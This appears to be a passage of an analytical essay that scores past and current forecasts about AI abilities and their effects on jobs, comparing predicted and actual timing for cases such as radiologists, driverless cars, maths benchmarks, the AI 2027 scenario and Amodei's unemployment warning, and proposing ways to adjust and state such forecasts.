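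However, the studies do not confirm how late things usually are. The 2018 study measured timing errors only for events that had happened, so the table is more comparable with it if we leave out the seven events that have not. The median ratio for the remaining fifteen entries is 1.8. In the 2018 study, the median error was zero for scenarios, models and non-numerical trends, and less than two years late for numerical trends. Memory probably explains part of this difference. Subject matter may explain another part, because the 2018 study included many forecasts of population and other slow-moving quantities, which rarely produce delays of decades.

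The larger samples also have selection problems. The Open Philanthropy Project, which commissioned the 2018 study, chose its documents partly for their analytical rigour. The researchers could not verify 43% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess. Muehlhauser, who ordered the study, found its results hard to learn from, partly because few forecasters had said how confident they were. He is also unconvinced by its comparison with random guesses.

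These studies contain few forecasts about jobs, so we can't use them to judge whether the warnings of mass unemployment were typical. The reviews of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections can help, because they score complete sets of official forecasts. Those forecasts got the direction of change right for most occupations and missed total employment by a few percent, a much smaller error than Wiener's or the Technocrats'. But the Bureau assumed that most of the economy would carry on roughly as before, so its record is only weak evidence about how accurate forecasts of a sharp break are.

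The larger samples suggest that a median ratio of nearly 3 overstates the usual delay. The studies that found no tendency for events to arrive late probably understate it, because they left out many predicted events that never happened. For forecasts of new technology in general, the typical ratio is probably between 1 and 3.

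## Forecasts about machine learning that have already fallen due

Machine learning programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Forecasts about them multiplied after 2012, when they began to recognize images much better than earlier software. Many of those forecasts had deadlines between 2017 and 2026, so we can score them the same way as the older ones. Forecasters usually expected effects on work too soon, as their predecessors had, but several expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve hard mathematics problems.

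### Jobs at high risk

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne made the best-known estimate about work, that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job. Frey and Osborne then described 702 occupations by nine skills that computers lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program learned how the skills related to the labels and gave each occupation a probability of automation. The researchers counted 70% or more as high risk.

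The program reproduced the labels well, which showed that the researchers had judged consistently but not that they were right about the jobs. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because cheap labour, regulation and public resistance could all slow the change. Many readers still took the 47% as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. If we read it that way and use the ten-year limit, the timing ratio is already more than 1.3. Total employment rose from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The twenty-year limit runs until 2033.

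Employment in the threatened occupations is a better test than total employment. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel followed 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8% that the Bureau had projected and slightly faster than total employment. The Bureau's projections for individual occupations were much less accurate.

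| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

Handel also calculated how unusual the feared losses would be. An occupation has to shrink by 25% a decade to lose 44% of its jobs in twenty years. Occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018 had started with only 9% of all jobs.

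Later checks used the 2013 risk scores themselves. ITIF (2022) pointed out that insurance underwriting, which had one of the highest scores, gained 16.4% more workers between 2013 and 2021. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, matched the scores to 70 occupations and found that employment in the high-risk ones fell by an average of 3% between 2019 and 2024. Moderate-risk occupations lost 6% and low-risk ones did better than both groups, while telemarketing jobs halved again.

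These averages are fragile. They count each occupation equally, however small, and one high-risk occupation, fashion and other models, grew by 131%. Without it, the high-risk group lost about 6%, the same as the moderate group. The 70 occupations were also the ones where an AI assistant was most or least useful, so they do not represent the whole economy. The period also includes the pandemic. But Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, also found gradual change and little sign of mass displacement in data for 2010 to 2023.

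Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores were a better guide to which jobs would shrink than to how soon. They put most office workers at high risk and most managers at low risk. Using official figures for 2025, Levanon found that clerical and sales jobs were falling sharply while much professional and managerial work was growing faster than before. More recent indexes of exposure to AI often rate professional work as highly as clerical work, and one of them was positively correlated with job growth. But from 2013 to 2018, the 2013 scores explained changes in employment no better than older measures of how routine a job was.

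### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Both limits have now passed, and radiologists are in greater demand than before. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations,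 according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. The prediction was partly right, since deep learning can match or beat a skilled radiologist at reading some kinds of image, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that it also makes mistakes a person would not make, so someone still has to check it. The advice was further off, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job and hospitals kept ordering more scans. At the Mayo Clinic, one radiologist uses an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Computers had the same effect on insurance clerks, who did each task faster while the number of tasks grew.

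Hinton has since said that he was right about the direction but wrong about the speed, and that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). A doctor in the second year of specialist training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of predictions like his.

### Driverless cars

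Frey and Osborne expected transport workers to be among the first to lose their jobs to computers, since firms were already developing driverless cars. In September 2012, when California passed a law to allow driverless cars on its roads, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million cars able to work as driverless taxis the following year.

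Brin's forecast came closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, began carrying selected members of the public around Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. The timing ratio is about 0.9 if the rides with an employee count, and about 1.6 if they don't.

The forecasts of mass use were much less accurate. By the end of 2025 Waymo sold rides in several American cities, but human drivers still provided the great majority of Lyft's rides, so Zimmer's ratio was already more than 1.8. Tesla started its first driverless taxi service in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. All three men ran companies that stood to gain from investors' confidence. Their errors resemble those about cotton pickers before 1948. A machine that works in one place under favourable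 conditions can still be many years from general use.

### Mathematics tests and medals

Forecasts of what language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) could do went wrong in the opposite direction. In August 2021 a university research group paid professional forecasters to predict the best score that any program would reach on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025.

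The best score reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022. The forecasters had expected the rise to take almost four years, but it took ten months, so the timing ratio was about 0.2. They also expected 57% on a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and the result was 68%. But they were too optimistic about how well programs would recognise images deliberately altered to fool them.

The size of the error in the 2022 MATH forecast depended on a single day, because Google's Minerva model set the record on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the best score was still around 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Progress on a test like this can come in jumps, so a forecast for one date may miss by a lot even if the forecaster has the average pace about right. The four-year forecast depended less on the exact day, but it was also wrong.

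In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted events related to global risks. Some were experts on each subject and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to outcomes that came true by mid-2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
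|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on the multiple-choice test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the best school-age mathematicians. The median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI became the first to reach the gold-medal score, according to South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's result. The timing ratios are about 0.4 for the experts and 0.2 for the superforecasters.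 A year later AI systems, including models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

Better language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were not independent, and the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about one in 30,000. The same people were far too optimistic about other technology, so general caution cannot explain why they underestimated AI. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Albright found a similar gap between computing and other fields in the forecasts of 1967.

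### Surveys of experts

In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was that AI would write high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do so by about 2023, after seven years instead of ten, which gives a timing ratio of 0.7. (The median date for driving a truck, 2027, has not come yet.) Experts underestimated the speed of progress in 2016 and again in 2022, though by less than professional forecasters did for the MATH benchmark in 2021.

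More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been closer. A survey around the start of 2025 collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score the answers.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
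| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Most of the respondents came through a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were among the most optimistic forecasters about AI's abilities, yet their forecasts were too low on two of the four tests. Some also made their forecasts after OpenAI announced a model in December 2024 that had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%.

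The respondents did worse on AI's effects, overestimating some and underestimating others. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses to alarm the public. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the gap.

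### Early abilities and late effects

Seven of these forecasts have dates precise enough to calculate a timing ratio. The first three rows are about services and jobs, and the rest are about tests or written work.

| Forecast | Years forecast | Years taken | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | 5–10 | more than 10 | more than 1–2 |
| Brin, 2012: driverless cars open to the public | 5 | 5–8 | 0.9–1.6 |
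| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides driverless | 5 | more than 9 | more than 1.8 |
| Professional forecasters, 2021: half marks on MATH | almost 4 | under 1 | 0.2 |
| Experts, 2022: Olympiad gold | 8 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 13 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Researchers, 2016: high-school essays | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |

The table fits the common view that AI's abilities arrive earlier than forecast and its effects on jobs later, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. Four of the seven rows depend on the same advance in language models, and two of those are about the same event. The table also mixes forecasts about tests, all of which researchers recorded in advance and scored, with Hinton's and Zimmer's, which are well known largely because they failed.

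The division between ability and effect may not be the right one, since driving a car and reading altered images are both abilities, and they arrived late or at best on time. The early successes were all on tasks where someone can put the whole task on a screen and check the answer, so AI developers can train on them and measure each improvement. In May 2026 the newsletter in Epoch AI's *AI in math* described the classic reasoning benchmarks as dead and advised test makers to give up at least one of their usual features, such as being short, text-only or easy to grade.

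Frey and Osborne's 2013 list of obstacles to automation was sensible, but they were wrong about the order in which the obstacles would be overcome, and the same distinction explains why. They thought that computers would first take over transport, office work and factory work, and would be unlikely to replace creative work within a decade or two. They gave mathematicians as an example of people protected by their originality. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics; at that time, most lorries and taxis still had drivers.

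In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the other five. By mid-August, AI had clearly managed the hardest Olympiad problem and a long video game, and probably a simple story game. It had not planned a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had documented it organizing a child's birthday party unaided. The author judged that mathematics was well ahead of the forecast and logistics about on track, and estimated that milestones overall were coming 30% to 50% faster than expected. Ten tasks scored by the person who chose them are weak evidence, and the author also warns that easily specified tasks are easier for AI.

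The predicted effects on jobs may also be late and only just beginning. Stanford researchers disagree about how much has happened so far. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records and also finds no displacement across the economy, but it finds that the employment gap for young workers in highly exposed jobs kept widening until mid-2026. It estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. The unemployment rate can miss such a change if employers stop hiring beginners instead of dismissing staff, since some of those beginners take other work or stay in education.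 The fall in clerical office jobs also came decades after the first warnings.

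## Adjusting current forecasts of the AI transition

Before correcting a current AI forecast for past errors, we have to know which event it predicts. Some forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 are about when a new kind of program will arrive, while others are about when it will be used at work, eliminate jobs or raise productivity. People often argue over these forecasts as if they all answered the same question.

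### What the current forecasts date

On 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That means between May 2026 and May 2030. American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, so the predicted rise had not happened by the earliest date.

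Amodei's account has shifted since then. In a January 2026 essay he described AI as a general substitute for human labour, but by May he was "changing the narrative", according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). In September the company described three levels of disruption, and in one of them AI removes one in five white-collar jobs in four years, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). That pace would remove 43% of white-collar jobs in a decade. Handel found that the occupations shrinking by 25% or more a decade had held only 9% of American jobs at the start.

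The scenario "AI 2027" is about when advanced AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. By the time they published it, their median forecasts were already later than 2027.

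They have revised their dates several times. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and become superintelligent around 2034. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their dates earlier. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

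Part of that shift came from new measurements, which suggested that the length of programming task AI can handle was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he thought the milestone required, from three years of human work to one. A forecast can therefore move because the forecaster has redefined the milestone.

Expert panels have given longer durations for broader events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy bodies, whose median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. In spring 2026 the same panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The organizers defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in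 every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. When we include the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, there is an even chance that it arrives by the late 2050s.

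Economists expect modest effects even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast was annual growth of 2.5% in 2030 and 2050, against 2.4% in 2025. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then they expected unemployment of only 6% that year, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), well below Amodei's 10–20%. They did expect labor force participation to fall from about 62% of adults to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. One weakness is that the final sample included only 121 of the 4,866 experts contacted. The economists who answered were younger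 and less published than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this changed little.

Official and academic productivity forecasts differ more. Karger and colleagues cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, which means less than half of the eventual gain would arrive in the first ten years. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, raising productivity by 4% to 14% after a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity growth.

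Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the longest transition. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the economy as electricity did, through slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". This forecast is hard to score because both twenty years and sixty would count as decades. Unless the change came early, nobody could show before the 2040s that it was too long.

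| Forecast | Stage | End point | Years from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Displacement | Half of entry-level office jobs gone | 1–5 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Arrival | Automated Coder | about 2 |
| Lifland, spring 2026 | Arrival | Automated Coder | about 4 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Diffusion | AI assists with 18% of US working hours | about 5 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Arrival | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 24 (middle half 13–39) |
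| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Payoff | Output 1.5% higher because of AI | 10 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Whole transition | Transformative effects | "decades" |

Most of these forecasts can be true together. An AI company could stop needing programmers in 2028, AI could assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, and national output could still be only 1.5% higher in 2035. Amodei's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the others because it allows at most five years for arrival and diffusion combined.

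Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many people's predictions, forecasts that total American employment will be 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. A 4% fall would mean several million fewer jobs, but it is far smaller and slower than the loss Amodei warned of.

### A worked adjustment

Some forecasters already adjust their own dates with a version of the timing ratio. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, or a timing ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. It calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario placed the Automated Coder about 20 months after publication, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33.

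This is a sensible way to update, but the forecasters were grading their own work. They left the older predictions out of the comparison, and they called the section on China's response in mid-2026 "more of a miss". The ratio also covers only the technology, so applying it to jobs would be a mistake.

Amodei's warning is harder to adjust because it combines several stages. We can take the end point to be AI doing half of the work that entry-level office staff did in the United States in May 2025. He did not divide up his outer limit of five years, so we can assume two years until a company sells a system that can do such work reliably, and three more until employers use it for half of the work. He gave no estimate of the adjustment period.

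The first adjustment uses older technologies as the reference class. The larger samples of forecasts suggested a typical timing ratio between 1 and 3. At those ratios, arrival would take two to six years and diffusion three to nine, putting the halfway point five to fifteen years after the forecast, between 2030 and 2040. The seven historical cases alone would put it around 2050, about 25 years after the forecast, because the median ratio for their short forecasts was almost 5. But those forecasts are in the record partly because they failed so badly.

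Recent forecasts about language models had ratios of 0.2 to 0.7, which would put arrival between October 2025 and October 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, the best AI agent in November 2026 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of them. If arrival means doing so on half, it has not quite happened, which rules out the shorter times and leaves 1.5 to 2 years. For diffusion, the better guide is the forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists, which had ratios from about 1 to more than 2. Ratios of 1 to 2 give three to six years, with the halfway point between late 2029 and 2033. If anything, 2033 is too early, because some of those forecasts are still unfulfilled and their ratios are rising.

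A third method uses measured durations instead of forecasts. Among Grübler's 265 cases, the rise from 10% to 90% most often took 15 to 30 years, and the rise from 10% to 50% takes half as long. If employers are using AI for 10% of this work when it arrives, the halfway point comes 7.5 to 15 years later, between 2034 and 2042. If they are using it for only 1%, the halfway point comes between 2042 and 2058.

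None of the older forecasters estimated how long adjustment would take, so there is no timing ratio for it and we have to use the historical record directly. Amodei's warning is about beginners, whose closest counterparts are the hand-loom weavers' sons, who may have found better work within a decade or two. Schneider and Vipond think that the technologies of the past fifty years mostly helped workers, whereas the textile machines of the Industrial Revolution were meant to replace them, like the AI that companies are now trying to build. If they are right, the weavers are a better comparison than the office computer, even though the computer is more recent and involved similar work. The last column below adds 10 to 20 years for adjustment.

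| Reference class | Arrival, years | Diffusion to half the work, years | AI does half the work | Adjustment ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older forecasts, ratio 1–3 | 2–6 | 3–9 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 |
| Machine learning forecasts | 1.5–2 | 3–6 | 2029–2033 | 2039–2053 |
| Measured spread of past technologies | 1.5–2 | 7.5–15 | 2034–2042 | 2044–2062 |

The second and third rows start from the same arrival date, but their dates for AI doing half the work do not overlap. The choice of reference class therefore matters more than the arithmetic, and much more than the split of Amodei's five years into two and three. That split makes no difference in the first row, because both stages have the same ratio.

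The dates also assume that the event will happen, and no ratio can correct that assumption. Five of the six dated forecasts of displacement in the historical cases had not come true when last measured. The table therefore shows when the change would come if it comes, and the chance that it never does needs a separate estimate.

The other assumption is that half of the jobs disappear when AI does half of the work. That is true only if the amount of work stays the same, as Leontief and Duchin wrongly assumed about typing. If cheaper office work leads firms to order 50% more of it and AI does half, people still do 75% of the original amount. If the volume doubles, no jobs disappear. The date when AI does half of the work is therefore the earliest date when half of the jobs could be lost.

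### The case that history misleads

The strongest evidence that AI is unlike earlier technologies is how fast its abilities have grown. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent could do 2.5% of its projects as well as a professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If the score follows the usual S-shaped curve, at that pace it would rise from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. Use of the cotton picker took sixteen years to rise from 10% to 90%.

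The AI's test score measures what it can do, while the cotton picker's share of the harvest measures how much farmers used it. The test also consists of projects that a client can order and receive as files, whereas many junior employees spend part of their day on tasks that nobody has written down. But AI went from completing almost none of these projects to completing 40% of them in a year, which gives employers much less time to prepare than cotton growers had for the mechanical picker.

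Expert panels have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a programming task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the hours a human expert would need. AI could then complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, tested a model that reached 3.1 hours. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, while Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months would put that around the end of 2026.

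AI also reaches its users more easily. A factory owner had to rebuild to benefit from electric motors, and a cotton grower had to finance a large machine, but anyone with a telephone or a computer can use a chatbot the same day. More than a billion people now use one. This removes the wait for equipment, which accounted for much of the delay in the older cases. But people with easy access may still not use AI heavily, as happened with earlier technologies in developing economies.

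AI may also speed up its own development, which neither the power loom nor the tractor did. The AI Futures Project tries to measure this with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

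Kokotajlo takes the present speedup factor as 2 and assumes that the gain, which is the factor minus one, doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder to arrive when the factor reaches 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure, 1.04, requires almost nine doublings and gives spring 2030. Starting from the 4 in the staff survey gives the second half of 2027. These dates span more than two years because nobody knows how much AI is speeding up programmers today.

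Schneider and Vipond argue more generally against relying on recent experience. An economist in 1750 with excellent data on the previous decades, they write, could not have predicted the next century. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that slow early effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies, because a very different technology could also begin slowly. The reasoning is valid, but it also means that a quiet labour market so far gives both sceptics and enthusiasts little reason to change their views.

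### What could still slow the change

In a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that several "speed limits" delay the economic effects of new AI abilities, including the need to build products, change how organizations work and satisfy regulators. They conclude that Amodei's prediction is unlikely to come true.

History best supports adjusting for the need to reorganize, which held back the gains from electric motors. Offices have approval rules, filing systems and contracts written for people. A firm that adds AI without changing these is in roughly the position of a mill owner who used a new motor to turn the old shafts. New firms don't have this problem because they can arrange their work around AI from the beginning, as the owners of new factories could with electric motors. If many new firms take business from older ones, the transition could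 go faster than the older firms reorganize.

Liability slows adoption wherever mistakes are expensive. A hospital or law firm is still liable for a wrong diagnosis or faulty contract produced by a program, so it pays someone to check the program's work. This keeps people employed and limits the savings, as it has in radiology. Checking will decrease if programs become reliable enough for insurers to cover their work unchecked, but past cases offer no good way to predict when that will happen.

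Regulation is the least predictable factor, because governments can tighten or loosen it quickly. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project has avoided the problem by explicitly forecasting for a world in which development goes as fast as is technically possible. Readers of its earlier forecasts could not tell whether the dates allowed for government action, and the forecasters admit that they had not thought much about it.

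Most of the expert disagreement is about these obstacles. Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will progress. Faster progress on tests will therefore not resolve this disagreement. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 can still believe, as the median economist does, that unemployment would be 6% in a world where machines surpass people at most tasks.

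Other economists rely on the history of employment. In comments collected by the Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, Chad Syverson expected heavy job losses in some occupations but thought "adoption frictions" and other forces would limit the total. Ivan Werning noted that earlier automation had not caused high overall unemployment, but said AI might be different.

A former human resources executive, Thomas Beck, went much further in The Washington Times (2026), writing that the grim predictions "are refuted by history". He is mostly right about total employment, which grew after mechanized farming and after the computer. But he also reassures readers that the textile industry employed more people than ever "within decades" of the Luddites, and those decades were a hand-loom weaver's working life. The historical record is strong evidence against forecasts of permanent mass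 unemployment, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that one group of workers will do badly for twenty years.

### The employment evidence of 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests firms may be hiring fewer beginners, but it doesn't show a general loss of jobs. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured a 13% gap between young workers in the most exposed occupations and their peers. In the 2026 revision, the gap was 19%. If it kept growing by six points a year, it would reach 50% in about 2031, a year after Amodei's limit. This projection is rough because the two versions are not strictly comparable, the gap is relative to other young workers, and it covers only the most exposed occupations.

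Studies from other countries disagree about the cause. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no visible fall in total headcount. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, firms using it should have cut back most. A general slowdown in hiring would explain the Canadian and Danish results better.

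Unemployment figures show even less. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer with enough AI use at work to detect an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was not sharply higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase for 2026.

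These results are consistent if employers are slowing recruitment and the people they would have hired are finding other work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. If so, those people's earnings in the other work matter most, and none of these figures measures them.

Whether AI is raising productivity is just as disputed. In February 2026 officials cut their estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economy still grew, so output per worker must have risen, and Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that the gains from AI were becoming visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures. In the late 1990s officials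 heavily revised their first productivity figures, which is a reason to wait before siding with either of them.

### Stating and updating a forecast

Past cases suggest several ways to make forecasts of the AI transition more useful. The first is to name an end point that others can check. Amodei's warning could become a forecast that, by May 2030, payroll records will show half as many Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI as in May 2025. That forecast could be proven wrong, and readers could see that it doesn't cover older workers or the overall unemployment rate. "Over decades" also needs an end point that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor could forecast, for example, the share of working hours that AI will do without human help in 2035.

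A forecast should give a range, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, and it should separately give the chance that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question does both. Lifland's allowance for model error is also worth copying. His group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone close to the Automated Coder, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model he could not identify. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

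Forecasters should state from the start whether they assume no new laws, no recession and continued investment in computing. Otherwise they can always blame a missed date on something else, as the automation commission of 1966 could blame any rise in unemployment on public policy. The conditions should also be specific enough that the forecast can be proved wrong, because a condition like "unless governments intervene" excuses almost any delay.

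Forecasters should update regularly but only partially. Every few months, they can compare the time events have taken with the time the forecast allowed, and move their estimate of the pace part of the way towards the new reading. If the old estimate was that events were running at 60% of the forecast speed and the latest reading is 90%, moving a third of the way gives 70%. Moving further each time means learning faster but reacting to more false alarms, the same trade-off that Edge and colleagues found in productivity forecasts. Each year that passes without a forecast event also rules out the shortest durations, as the first eighteen months have done for the quickest version of Amodei's warning.

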